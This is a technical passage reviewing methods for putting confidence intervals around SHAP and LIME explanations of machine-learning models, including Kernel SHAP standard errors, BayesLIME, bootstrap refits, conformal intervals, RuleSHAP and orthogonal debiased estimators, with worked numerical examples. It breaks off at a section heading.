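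Error bars around a single fitted model can cover only variation in SHAP's coalitions or LIME's perturbed copies, the background sample and the cases explained. Golchian and Wright point out that such intervals understate the variance for anyone drawing conclusions about the data-generating process.

### The standard error of Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP's regression gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition, meaning every subset of covariates treated as known. But thirty covariates have about a billion coalitions, so the software uses a sample of them, and the coefficients depend on which coalitions are in the sample.

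Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, showed how to calculate a standard error for them. In their experiments the error was almost all variance, with negligible bias, and the variance fell in proportion to 1/n for n coalitions. An analyst can therefore compute the SHAP values several times from small batches of m coalitions, see how much they vary, and scale the result:

Cov(β̂ₙ) ≈ (m/n) Cov(β̂ₘ)

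For example, if a covariate's SHAP values from 20 batches of 100 coalitions have a standard deviation of 0.09, the estimate from all 2,000 coalitions has a standard error of about 0.09/√20 = 0.02.

Covert and Lee suggest stopping once the largest standard error is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest SHAP values. The same formula predicts how many coalitions this will take. If the fraction is 3% after 2,000 coalitions, reaching 1% takes nine times as many, or 18,000. They also recommend pairing each coalition with its complement, the set of covariates it leaves out. Across four datasets, this reduced the number of coalitions needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14.

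For some models, this standard error is zero. One example is the logistic regression that Sidebotham and Jones fitted to 400 simulated heart-surgery patients, assuming it has no product terms. On the log-odds scale, every payout is then an exact sum of one term per covariate, so Kernel SHAP's regression fits perfectly once it has enough coalitions to determine the coefficients. The SHAP values for kidney disease would differ between a patient with the disease and one without by exactly the fitted log odds ratio, which is 0.35 (the logarithm of 1.42). But the confidence interval for that log odds ratio runs from −0.13 to 0.83. The SHAP standard error includes none of this uncertainty, which comes from the training sample.

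### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put LIME and Kernel SHAP in Bayesian form. Their likelihood treats the model's output y for an altered copy z as a linear combination of the coded covariates plus an error:

y = φᵀz + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

Here φ contains the coefficients and π(z) is the weight of the copy, so the error variance is smaller for copies with more weight. The priors are

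φ | σ² ~ N(0, σ²I) and σ² ~ Inv-χ²(n₀, σ₀²)

with n₀ and σ₀² both set to 10⁻⁶, which makes the prior on σ² almost uninformative. Let Z be the matrix of copies, Π the diagonal matrix of their weights and Y the model's outputs. The posterior is then

φ | σ², Z, Y ~ N(φ̂, σ²V), where V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀΠY

BayesLIME's posterior mean φ̂ equals the coefficients that LIME returns with a ridge penalty of 1. BayesLIME adds a 95% credible interval for each coefficient, a range that contains 95% of the coefficient's posterior probability. BayesSHAP does the same with Kernel SHAP's weights.

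The error ε is the misfit of the linear surrogate. It looks random only because the copies are random, since a fitted classifier normally gives the same output whenever it scores the same copy. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of copies grows, the uncertainty about φ goes to zero and the variance of ε approaches the surrogate's remaining misfit. A coefficient can therefore have a narrow interval even when the surrogate approximates the model badly.

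They also derive a rule for choosing the number of copies. After S initial copies, the number still needed for a 95% interval is

G = 4s² / [π̄ (W/1.96)²] − S

where s² is the weighted mean squared misfit, π̄ is the average weight and W is the desired width. The derivation sets W/1.96 equal to the posterior standard deviation, so W is really half the width of the interval. Someone who wants an interval 0.1 wide from end to end should enter 0.05, which quadruples the total number of copies. The answer also varies greatly between cases. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the rule called for anything from 200 to 20,000 copies at the stricter settings.

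Slack and colleagues checked the coverage of 95% intervals computed from 100 copies. They took the "true" coefficients from explaining the same model again with 10,000 copies. Across two tabular datasets and eleven classes of images, the intervals contained these coefficients 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. For the German credit data, the model was a random forest that classified 72.5% of test cases correctly, but the coverage calculation did not use this accuracy.

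BayesSHAP's coverage was below 90% on both tabular datasets, possibly because its likelihood makes the error variance depend on the weights. Kernel SHAP's weights come from the Shapley formula, which does not account for where a linear surrogate fits badly.

### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Suppose there are two yes/no covariates and 400 training cases, with 100 for each combination of values. The true probability of a yes is 0.30 for everyone, so neither covariate has any association with the outcome. The classifier predicts the share of yeses among the training cases with the same combination:

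| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Differences of this size are unremarkable with 100 cases per cell. To explain a prediction for someone with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, let LIME draw all four combinations equally often and give the copies equal weight. The coefficient for x₁ approaches the average of 0.03 and 0.13, which is 0.08. The best linear surrogate misses each of the four predictions by 0.025, so if we ignore the small influence of the prior, the half-width of the BayesLIME interval is 1.96 × 2 × 0.025/√N for N copies:

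| Copies | 95% interval for x₁ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 to 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 0.077 to 0.083 |
| 10,000 | 0.079 to 0.081 |

The coefficient would be zero with the true probabilities, but each interval excludes zero, and drawing more copies only narrows it around 0.08. A linear regression of the 400 observed outcomes on the two covariates also gives a coefficient of 0.08, but with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.17.

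SHAP has no computational error here, because the software can evaluate all four coalitions. If the training cases serve as the background sample, the SHAP value of x₁ for this person is exactly 0.0525, although it should be zero.

### Choosing the copies

Slack and colleagues also proposed choosing copies instead of drawing them all at random, favouring those whose outputs the surrogate predicts with the most uncertainty. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, refine this idea. Their method, EAGLE, scores each candidate copy by

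π(z) zᵀVz

The factor zᵀVz is large for copies that would help to estimate poorly determined coefficients, while π(z) keeps the search close to the case. Choosing the copy with the highest score provably maximises the expected information about the coefficients from the next query.

On six datasets, EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce the overall uncertainty about the coefficients as much as BayesLIME did with 500. Its explanations were also more repeatable. In the German credit data, the top-five lists from repeated runs had an average overlap of 0.78, compared with 0.63 for BayesLIME, on a scale where 1 means identical lists.

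The saving matters most when the model is slow to query. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, an explanation from 500 queries took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with ordinary LIME. If LIME's running time grows in proportion to the number of copies, LIME could process about 40,000 random copies in the time EAGLE takes for 500 selected ones.

The theoretical guarantee assumes that the model's outputs follow a linear function plus noise. If the model is curved near the case, LIME's coefficients depend on where the perturbed copies lie, so selecting the copies can change both what the coefficients estimate and how precise they are. Slack and colleagues checked for this problem on photographs and found that their selection rule converged to nearly the same explanation as random sampling.

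### When the background changes

Kernel SHAP's standard error treats the background sample as fixed. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the person the same but redrew a background of 100 cases for each run. For one applicant whom a credit model confidently rejected, two runs had no covariate in common among their top three. Some of the variation may come from the sampling of coalitions, which the software did not let them fully control.

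On the smaller datasets, retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, and the reverse was true on the larger ones. One would expect this if more training data makes the model more stable while SHAP's background sample stays at 100 cases.

In a linear model, the SHAP value is βⱼ times xⱼ minus its mean in the background sample, so sampling error in that mean carries over to the SHAP value. With 100 background cases, the standard error of the mean is a tenth of the covariate's standard deviation. For a normally distributed covariate, the resulting standard error of the SHAP value is about an eighth of the mean absolute SHAP value. This error could reorder the covariates in one person's explanation. But it shifts everyone's SHAP value for the covariate by the same amount, so the slope of SHAP values plotted against xⱼ, which gives the log odds ratio, does not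 change.

Some analysts replace the background sample with a few cluster centres found by K-means. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs more consistent, but the results could differ sharply from those with the full training data as background. They treat the background distribution as part of the estimand, so the more consistent runs may be estimating a different quantity.

Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, calculate the full range of SHAP values over a set of possible covariate distributions. They consider binary classifiers with independent binary covariates, where the probability that each covariate equals 1 lies somewhere in a given interval. Because the SHAP value is linear in each probability separately, its maximum and minimum occur when each probability is at one end or the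 other of its interval.

In their example, the classifier returns 1 when at most one of the covariates x, y and z equals 1. For a case in which all three are 0, the SHAP value of z is

p_z(3p_x + 3p_y − 4p_x p_y) / 6

If p_x and p_y are both one half, this equals p_z/3. Raising p_z from 0.25 to 0.75 increases the SHAP value of z from 0.08 to 0.25, while the values for x and y rise only from 0.15 to 0.19. So z moves from last to first, although the model and the case are the same.

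Cifuentes and colleagues applied the method to a decision tree for California house prices with eight covariates, which required checking 256 combinations of endpoints. When they estimated the probabilities from five samples, each containing 12.8% of the data, the complete ranking still depended on the distribution in 10 of 20 cases. The number of combinations doubles with each covariate. They prove that the general problem is NP-complete even for decision trees, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. The ranges can show how an explanation might change in a population where the covariates are distributed differently. However, they apply only if the classifier stays the same, and they have no stated confidence level.

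### What the φ-table's p-values test

The φ-table looks most like ordinary regression output. To build it, an analyst ranks the covariates by mean absolute SHAP, keeps the top few, and regresses the model's output f(X) on them after standardising all the variables. Each selected covariate gets a coefficient, a robust standard error, a confidence interval and a p-value.

Let S be the selected set, X̃ the standardised covariates in it, and Z̃ the standardised model output. The coefficients estimate

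β* = Σ⁻¹ E[X̃ Z̃], where Σ = E[X̃ X̃ᵀ]

These are the weights in the best linear prediction of the model's output from the selected covariates. The null hypothesis for covariate j is

H₀: β*ⱼ = 0, for this fitted model and this set S

The null hypothesis is that covariate j has no weight in that linear prediction, in the population from which the explained cases came. The hypothesis does not involve the outcome Y, so a small p-value is not evidence that the covariate is associated with the outcome. A large p-value does not show that the model does not use the covariate. In a φ-table for California house prices, average occupancy ranked second by SHAP but had a coefficient of −0.03 and a p-value of 0.56. The model used occupancy, but in a way that a single straight line could not summarise.

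The two-covariate example shows how misleading a small p-value can be. *φ-Table* covers regression models and leaves classification to later work, but the same calculation works for predicted probabilities. With 400 explained cases, split equally among the four combinations, the standardised coefficient for x₁ is 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 0.88 and a p-value far below 0.001. Regressing the observed outcomes on the same covariates gives a p-value of 0.08. The p-values differ because the predictions are only 0.025 from their regression line, whereas the outcomes have a standard deviation of about 0.46 around theirs. Explaining more cases, even ones without known outcomes, would make the φ-table's p-value smaller still.

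The p-values also don't account for the selection of covariates, which the procedure chooses because their SHAP values are large in the same cases. A test used generated outcomes and real covariates from seven datasets, and its targets were again properties of the fitted model. The 95% intervals contained these targets 97% to 100% of the time in six datasets, but only 75% of the time in the California housing data.

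### Adding cases to a tree's leaves

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for a small part of the uncertainty from the training sample. It keeps the splits of a decision tree or random forest fixed and calculates how the SHAP values could change if a few more cases, with unknown outcomes, fell into the leaves. For example, a leaf with 20 yeses among 60 training cases predicts 0.333. One more case would change the prediction to 20/61 or 21/61, giving a range from 0.328 to 0.344.

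When the splits and the background are fixed, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaves' predictions, so ranges for those predictions give ranges for the SHAP values. The user chooses the total number of extra cases, and the pessimistic version of the method finds the way of distributing them among the leaves that changes a SHAP value most. This can identify attributions that depend on leaves with very few training cases.

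The ranges have no fixed coverage, because their width depends on how many extra cases the user picks. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for a proportion of 20 out of 60 is about 0.24 wide, and matching that width would take about 19 extra cases in that leaf alone. Zhu and colleagues also deliberately leave out the possibility that a new training sample could produce different splits.

### How much precision is enough?

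Intervals around a fixed model help check whether the software has computed an explanation precisely enough. In one of Slack and colleagues' COMPAS examples, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that no covariate was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies, being female clearly ranked first. Without the intervals, someone might have reported a ranking that was due to chance in the sampling. An auditor who only wants to know how a particular classifier behaves near a case may need no other kind of precision, provided that the surrogate also fits well.

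A researcher interested in associations only needs the computational error to be small compared with the error from the training sample. In the two-covariate example, the LIME coefficient has a computational standard error of 0.005 with 100 copies, while the training sample contributes a standard error of 0.0458. The combined standard error is 0.0461. Using 10,000 copies would reduce it only to 0.0458, but quadrupling the number of training cases would reduce it to about 0.023.

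## Does refitting the model give valid intervals?

To estimate the error from the training sample, an analyst needs to know how much the attributions would vary if the classifier had learned from different people. The usual method is the bootstrap:

1. Draw n cases at random from the n training cases, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Train the classifier again on the new sample.
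3. Recompute the attributions with the new classifier.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

The interval then reflects variation in the training sample, and in the random seed and tuning if the analyst varies them, but not in the choice of model family.

Refitting the model works in the example with 400 training cases and two covariates unrelated to the outcome. The bootstrap interval for the LIME coefficient of x₁ runs from about −0.01 to 0.17, which contains the true value of zero and matches the confidence interval from the linear regression. But the classifier predicts the share of yeses in each cell, which is an unbiased estimate of the true probability. Most classifiers are biased, and refitting them doesn't remove the bias.

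### Errors that every refit repeats

Suppose a covariate's true coefficient on the log-odds scale is 1, but a penalised logistic regression shrinks it to 0.8 on average, with a standard error of 0.05. Every refit applies the same penalty, so the bootstrap coefficients also cluster around 0.8, and the interval is about 0.70 to 0.90. The slope of the covariate's SHAP values equals its coefficient, so a reader would infer an odds ratio between 2.0 and 2.5, when the true odds ratio is 2.7.

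Over repeated samples, such intervals would contain the true coefficient only about 2% of the time. More bootstrap samples would not help, because the estimator's bias needs to be corrected.

A learner can also assign high importance to the wrong covariate in every refit. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi, 2024) gives an example in which the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and x₃ is a noisy copy of x₁ + x₂. Boosted trees split on x₃ first because it has the highest correlation with the outcome. If its noise is independent of the noise in the outcome, x₃ has no association with the outcome given x₁ and x₂. (In the paper's formula, x₃ contains the same error term as the outcome, which would give it a real conditional association.) Nearly every bootstrap refit would split on x₃ first, so the interval for its importance would exclude zero.

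De Marchi and colleagues recommend refitting the model without the covariate to see whether accuracy falls. They argue that only this can guarantee zero importance for unnecessary covariates, because altering an input that a fixed model uses always makes its predictions worse. Their proof assumes that a model can have the lowest possible loss and still use an unnecessary covariate. With squared error or log loss, however, a model with the lowest possible loss must equal the regression function wherever there are data, so it can depend on an unnecessary covariate only at combinations of covariate values that never occur. Their objection is therefore about extrapolation and imperfect models, though almost every model in practice is imperfect.

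### Importance scores that are never zero

Another problem is that mean absolute SHAP is positive whenever the model's predictions vary at all with the covariate. In the example with 400 cases, x₁ has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.04 under the fitted model and zero under the true probabilities. The bootstrap interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.08, which excludes zero. A nominal 95% interval would miss the true value in practically every sample.

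The bootstrap also increases the upward bias, because each resample adds new noise to the noise already in the data. If an irrelevant covariate's coefficient in a linear model has a standard error of s, the coefficient's absolute value averages 0.80s over repeated samples. The absolute values of the bootstrap coefficients average 1.13s. A signed summary, such as the slope of the covariate's SHAP values, does not have this problem.

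Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data by integrating Bayesian regression*, explain why an interval for a non-negative importance score excludes zero even for pure noise: zero is at the very edge of the possible values. They also tested two procedures that researchers use to attach significance to importance scores. They simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 cases, each with five relevant covariates and 25 irrelevant ones:

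- **Intervals for random-forest importance.** These wrongly declared an irrelevant covariate significant in 97.5% of tests. Spadaccini and colleagues suspect that the out-of-bag predictions behind these intervals may contribute bias. (An out-of-bag prediction for a case uses only the trees that did not train on it.)
- **Screening by SHAP, then regression.** They trained XGBoost, kept the eight covariates with the highest mean absolute SHAP, and ran a linear regression on the same data. Of the irrelevant covariates that got through the screening, 22% were significant at the 5% level.

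As with the φ-table, the p-values ignore the selection of covariates. Running the regression on separate data avoids the problem.

### Regressing the outcome on SHAP values

Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, proposes a way to check attributions against observed outcomes. The analyst trains a model on one part of the data, computes SHAP values for the held-out part, and fits what Joseph calls a Shapley regression:

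yᵢ = φ₀ + Σₖ βₖ φₖ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here φₖ(xᵢ) is the SHAP value of covariate k for case i. The dependent variable is the real outcome, whereas the φ-table uses the model's output. βₖ is 1 if the model has learned the covariate's contribution correctly and 0 if the covariate's SHAP values are only noise. Joseph considers a component robust if its confidence interval excludes 0 and includes 1.

The test of βₖ = 1 can detect the shrinkage in the penalised example. Joseph focuses on continuous outcomes, but for a yes/no outcome one could use a logistic regression on log-odds SHAP values. If the model's coefficient is 0.8 when the true value is 1, the SHAP values are 20% too small and the Shapley regression gives a coefficient of about 1.25. With enough held-out cases, the interval for this coefficient will exclude 1. Multiplying 1.25 by 0.8 recovers the true value.

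However, a coefficient of 1 doesn't prove that the model has learned the right shape. Suppose the expected outcome equals x, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a model predicts −0.5 for every negative x and 0.5 for every positive x. The Shapley regression gives a coefficient of exactly 1, although the model has missed the slope on both sides of zero. The coefficient also doesn't measure the size or direction of the association. Joseph reports these separately and takes the direction from the sign of an ordinary linear regression coefficient, which is not informative if the association is U-shaped.

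The confidence intervals require the SHAP values to be accurate enough that their own error is negligible in the regression. Flexible models often learn too slowly for this. If a model's error falls in proportion to m^−ξ, where m is the number of training cases, Joseph limits the number of held-out cases to m^2ξ. In a simulation, Joseph estimated ξ for three kinds of model, which gives these limits for 10,000 training cases:

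| Model | ξ | Most held-out cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.25 | 100 |
| Neural network | 0.28 | about 170 |
| Support vector machine | 0.33 | about 440 |

To avoid wasting data, the analyst can divide the cases into many parts and hold out each part in turn. The final estimate is the median of the estimates, and the final interval runs from the median lower limit to the median upper limit. Combining the intervals this way doubles the allowed error rate, so 95% intervals from the separate parts yield a 90% interval.

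The one-sided test of βₖ = 0 in Joseph's paper is not valid without a held-out sample, even for a linear regression, although Joseph states that it is. When both steps use the same data, every βₖ in the linear case is exactly 1, and its t-statistic is the absolute value of the original coefficient's t-statistic. A one-sided test at the 5% level then rejects a true null hypothesis 10% of the time. The false rejection rate is likely to be much higher for a model that overfits, such as the untuned XGBoost in the drug-trial simulation by Harun and colleagues.

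In Joseph's simulation, the outcome was t + t·x₁ + x₁·x₂ plus noise, where t was a randomly assigned treatment. As the sample grew to 10,000 cases, the regression coefficients of the three real components approached 1, and the intervals for three components absent from the formula mostly included zero. Individual attributions could still be inaccurate. The random forest reproduced the interaction between t and x₁ poorly, while the support vector machine reproduced it almost perfectly. The simulation measured whether the coefficients converged, but not how often the intervals covered the true values.

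### Intervals for the best model's explanation

In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) define the target as the explanation of the best model in a chosen class. This is the explanation of the regression function if the class contains it, and of the closest model in the class otherwise. They propose three ways to build an interval around a SHAP value or another numerical explanation.

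The **frequentist** method uses a bound ε from learning theory. With 95% probability, every model's training loss is within ε of its expected loss on new data. The model with the lowest expected loss then has a training loss at most 2ε above the lowest training loss of any model. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest explanation among all models that meet this condition. Finding these extremes is usually a hard optimisation problem, and an approximate search can miss them and return an interval that is too narrow.

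In the Bayesian approach, the analyst specifies a prior over models, draws models from the posterior, explains each one with SHAP or LIME, and uses percentiles of the explanations as the interval. The interval's guarantee requires exact draws, which are impractical for most neural networks.

**The conformal method** needs a prior but no posterior. The analyst draws a model from the prior, uses it to generate artificial outcomes for the real covariates, trains a new model on them, and records the distance between the two models' explanations. After 100 repetitions, the 96th smallest distance is the margin on either side of the explanation from the real data.

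The conformal margin allows for bias, because the artificial data go through the same training procedure. Suppose again that a learner shrinks coefficients by 20% with a standard error of 0.05, and let the prior for the true coefficient be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The margin is then about 0.40, so an estimate of 0.8 gives an interval from 0.40 to 1.20, which contains the true value of 1. But the 95% coverage is guaranteed only on average over the prior. The intervals contain a true coefficient of 1 almost every time, but they contain one of 2.5 only about 3% of the time.

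Marx and colleagues tested the methods on linear models with three covariates, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They drew 100 sets of true coefficients and generated 100 cases from each. They also tested a naive method that uses the spread of 100 ridge regressions without any further adjustment:

| Method | Guarantee | Measured coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive refits | none | 51% | 0.25 |
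| Frequentist | at least 95% for any true model in the class | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | at least 95% posterior probability, given the data | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | at least 95% on average over the prior | 96% | 1.05 |

The naive refits seem to have used subsamples, which can vary much less than bootstrap samples, so the 51% should not be taken as the ordinary bootstrap's coverage. But part of the failure would affect the bootstrap too, because ridge regression spreads an effect across correlated covariates. If the true coefficients of the correlated pair are 1 and 0, a penalty of 1 gives estimates that average about 0.75 and 0.25.

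The test also never included an irrelevant covariate, because coefficients drawn from a normal distribution are never exactly zero. A Bayesian interval for an irrelevant covariate's mean absolute SHAP would have the same problem as the bootstrap, since the covariate would have some importance in every model drawn from the posterior.

When the true coefficients had a mean of 1 instead of the prior's 0, Bayesian coverage fell to 75%, while conformal coverage was 99%. The size of the Bayesian drop is puzzling, because an exact posterior should have kept its coverage near 95%. The error in the prior concerns the third coefficient and the sum of the correlated pair's coefficients, and 100 cases determine both quite precisely.

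Marx and colleagues applied the conformal method to neural networks on real data. Displacement, horsepower and weight had high importance and narrow intervals in a dataset on cars' fuel consumption. For wine quality, the intervals overlapped too much to support a clear ranking. The prior in these examples was a distribution over the networks' weights, so the guarantee holds on average over outcomes generated by random networks. It is hard to know whether real fuel consumption or wine quality resembles those outcomes. These examples also don't measure coverage, because the true importances are unknown.

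### Ranges over equally good models

The frequentist method resembles a common response to model multiplicity, which is to report the range of a covariate's importance across all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. Marx and colleagues note that Dong and Rudin developed such a method for a restricted class of models. If the range covers several model families, it also reflects the choice of family, which bootstrap refits leave out.

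The difference lies in how good a model has to be to enter the set. Suppose an outcome is a slope times a standardised covariate plus noise with variance 1, and the set contains every slope whose mean squared error on the training data is at most 0.01 above the minimum. This range always extends 0.10 on either side of the estimated slope, whatever the sample size:

| Training cases | Margin of the range | Margin of a 95% confidence interval | Coverage of the range |
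|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 68% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | nearly 100% |

The range contains the slopes that fit this sample about equally well. It doesn't account for how the best slope would vary from sample to sample, so its coverage depends on whether the chosen tolerance suits the sample size.

The range is a 95% confidence interval only if the tolerance is 3.84/n, where n is the number of training cases. In a linear model with known noise variance, the same tolerance works for any single coefficient when the other coefficients are free to adjust. The range then also reflects correlation between covariates. With 100 cases and a correlation of 0.99 between two covariates, the margin for either coefficient is 1.39 instead of 0.20.

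Boosted trees and neural networks have no comparably simple tolerance. The learning-theory bound used by Marx and colleagues can replace it for some model classes, but the resulting intervals are much less precise. Their frequentist intervals were about four times as wide as the Bayesian ones, even for a linear model with three covariates.

### RuleSHAP

A Bayesian model can carry its uncertainty through to the SHAP values without refitting. Spadaccini and colleagues use this approach in RuleSHAP, which they built for epidemiological data. The model is a linear regression on the covariates and on yes/no rules, such as "older than 50 and female", taken from a random forest. A horseshoe prior pulls most coefficients close to zero but leaves large ones nearly unchanged. RuleSHAP computes marginal SHAP values for every draw from the posterior, which gives a 95% credible interval for each person's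 SHAP value for each covariate. These SHAP values can be positive or negative, so their intervals can include zero.

If the same outcomes determine both the rules and their coefficients, the rules will appear to fit better than they do, which can create false confidence. RuleSHAP therefore generates its rules from artificial outcomes, drawn at random around the out-of-bag predictions of an initial forest. This makes the rules less sensitive to noise in the sample. Spadaccini and colleagues cite theoretical results on the good coverage of horseshoe regression, but those results apply to a fixed set of terms, and good coverage has not been proved for the whole procedure.

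Spadaccini and colleagues applied RuleSHAP to 10,000 participants in HELIUS, a health study of different ethnic groups in the Netherlands. As a check, they added four covariates of random noise, and none had significant SHAP values. They also found that the association between age and cholesterol differed between women and men, with the largest difference above age 52. Higher glucose was associated with lower cholesterol, which they say may be because the analysis did not account for diabetes diagnosis or treatment. The credible intervals do not account for covariates missing from the model.

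Simulations with 500 to 3,000 cases compared RuleSHAP with two other Bayesian models: HorseRule, an earlier rule-based method, and BART, which adds up many small trees. About 80% of the variance in the outcome was noise. Of the three models, RuleSHAP produced intervals that excluded zero least often for irrelevant covariates and most often for relevant ones. The true SHAP value of an irrelevant covariate is zero, so the result for irrelevant covariates tests coverage.

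Spadaccini and colleagues did not measure whether the intervals for relevant covariates contained the true SHAP values, and they leave a thorough study of coverage to later work. Coverage may be a concern because RuleSHAP failed to detect a U-shaped effect in the smaller samples. Heavy shrinkage can produce intervals that miss real effects even when it keeps false positives rare. Fitting is also slow, taking about six hours with 1,000 cases and almost five days with 5,000.

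### Variation among the trees of one forest

*UbiQTree* (Dubey, Anžel et al., 2025) estimates uncertainty from a single random forest. It gives the trees random weights that favour those with better out-of-bag accuracy, uses the weights to draw many smaller forests, and computes SHAP values for each. The trees come from different bootstrap samples, so the differences between them partly reflect uncertainty from the training sample. But a forest averages over its trees, which removes much of this variation, and UbiQTree doesn't estimate how much would remain between whole forests trained on new data.

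The width of its intervals depends on a setting, α, which controls how evenly the random weights are spread. For the weighted average of the trees' SHAP values, the formula for the Dirichlet distribution gives

variance = (variance between trees) / (1 + α)

With α = 0.5, which Dubey and colleagues used for hospital data, the standard deviation is 82% of that between individual trees. With α = 99, it would be 10%. Drawing a limited number of trees adds some variation. No rule connects α to the number of training cases, so the intervals have no fixed confidence level.

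UbiQTree also uses the law of total variance to split the variance of SHAP values into two parts. The first is the average variance between models trained on the same data, and the second is the variance between the average results for different datasets. Dubey and colleagues call the first part "aleatoric" and the second, which comes from the choice of training data, "epistemic". "Aleatoric" usually means noise in the outcome that no model can remove, but here it means randomness in growing the trees, which an analyst can reduce by growing more of them.

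They then subtract a third term, "entanglement", which is not in the standard identity. Their algorithm computes it as the covariance between the means and the variances of the SHAP values. That covariance has the units of a SHAP value cubed, so it can't be part of a variance.

Dubey and colleagues applied UbiQTree to three medical datasets, none of which has known true attributions, and did not measure coverage. In the hospital data, the most important covariates also had the most variable SHAP values, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.89 depending on the length of stay. They interpret this as evidence that the model's reasoning is unreliable. But a covariate that no tree uses has a SHAP value of zero in every tree, and so no variability, so one would expect a positive correlation even in a reliable forest.

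## Which estimators have intervals with proven coverage?

The intervals proposed by Marx and colleagues have coverage guarantees, but the guarantees either depend on a prior or require very wide intervals. Another approach, from semiparametric statistics, is to define a population quantity without using any fitted model, then estimate it in a way that small errors in the fitted model hardly affect. Under stated conditions, a 95% interval then contains the quantity in about 95% of large samples.

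### First-order bias

Let μ₀(x) be the regression function and μ̂(x) the fitted model. Applying marginal SHAP to μ₀ gives each case a value φ(x) for the covariate of interest. Whitehouse and colleagues call φ the SHAP curve and estimate two summaries of it:

- mean absolute SHAP: θ₁ = E|φ(X)|
- mean squared SHAP: θ₂ = E[φ(X)²]

The plug-in estimate of θ₂ replaces φ with φ̂, the curve computed from the fitted model, and averages φ̂(X)² over the cases. For each case the error is

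φ̂² − φ² = 2φ(φ̂ − φ) + (φ̂ − φ)²

The term 2φ(φ̂ − φ) is proportional to the error in φ̂, and its average is the first-order bias. The other term is proportional to the square of the error, so it is much smaller when φ̂ is close to φ.

For example, suppose a covariate has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the other covariates, and a continuous outcome rises by 1 for each unit of it. Then θ₂ = 1. If a penalised regression shrinks the slope to 0.8, the plug-in estimate is 0.8² = 0.64.

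Sampling noise shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of cases, but the errors of flexible learners shrink more slowly. As the data grow, the first-order bias becomes large relative to the standard error, and coverage falls. Whitehouse and colleagues show that the plug-in estimate would require φ̂ to converge faster than n^(−1/2), which is generally impossible even for a simple parametric model.

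### The orthogonal correction

The remedy is to add an estimate of what the first-order term removed:

φ̂² + 2φ̂(φ − φ̂) = φ² − (φ̂ − φ)²

In the example this gives 0.64 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96. The remaining error of 0.04 is the square of the error in the slope.

Since φ is unknown, Whitehouse and colleagues estimate the correction from observed outcomes. Their score for θ₂ combines two independent cases, (X, Y) and (X′, Y′):

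m = φ̂(X)² + γ̂(X)[ψ(X, X′; μ̂) − φ̂(X)] + α̂(X′)[Y′ − μ̂(X′)]

- **φ̂(X)²** is the plug-in estimate.
- **ψ(X, X′; μ̂)** is the SHAP value that the model μ̂ gives the first case when the second case is the entire background sample. Its average over X′ is the exact SHAP value under μ̂, so the first bracket measures any error in computing or learning φ̂. The multiplier γ(x) = 2φ(x) is the derivative of φ², and converts an error in φ̂ into an error in its square.
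- **Y′ − μ̂(X′)** is the model's residual for the second case. The multiplier α(x′) measures how much an error in the model at x′ would change θ₂.

For covariate j, this last multiplier is

α(x′) = Σ w(S)[γ_{S∪j}(x′) ω_{S∪j}(x′) − γ_S(x′) ω_S(x′)]

The sum runs over the subsets S that exclude j, with the usual Shapley weights. γ_S(x′) is the average of γ(X) among cases that match x′ on the covariates in S. ω_S(x′) is the density ratio p(x′_S)p(x′₋S)/p(x′), which compares how often marginal SHAP creates the combination x′ with how often it occurs in the population.

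In the example, φ̂(x) = 0.8x follows exactly from the fitted model, so the second term of the score averages zero. The covariates are independent, so every density ratio is 1 and α̂(x′) = 1.6x′. The residual averages 0.2x′ for cases with covariate value x′, so the third term averages 0.32. Adding this to the plug-in estimate of 0.64 gives 0.96 again.

A score is Neyman orthogonal if its expected value has zero derivative with respect to each estimated function, evaluated at the true functions. Here the estimated functions are φ̂, μ̂, γ̂ and α̂. Small errors in them then affect the estimate only through squares and products of those errors.

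The cases in the score must be separate from those used to estimate the four functions. An overfitted model has small residuals on its own training cases, so the third term would correct little. Whitehouse and colleagues average the score over every pair of held-out cases, using each case in both roles. The interval is the usual θ̂ ± 1.96σ̂/√n, where σ̂²/n estimates the variance of this average.

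Their theorem requires the error in φ̂ to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). This is a much weaker requirement than n^(−1/2), because halving the error at a rate of n^(−1/4) takes sixteen times as much data rather than four. The product of the errors in α̂ and μ̂ must shrink faster than n^(−1/2), so a good estimate of one can compensate for a poor estimate of the other. Similar conditions apply to the pairs γ̂ and φ̂, and γ̂ and μ̂.

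### Smoothing the absolute value

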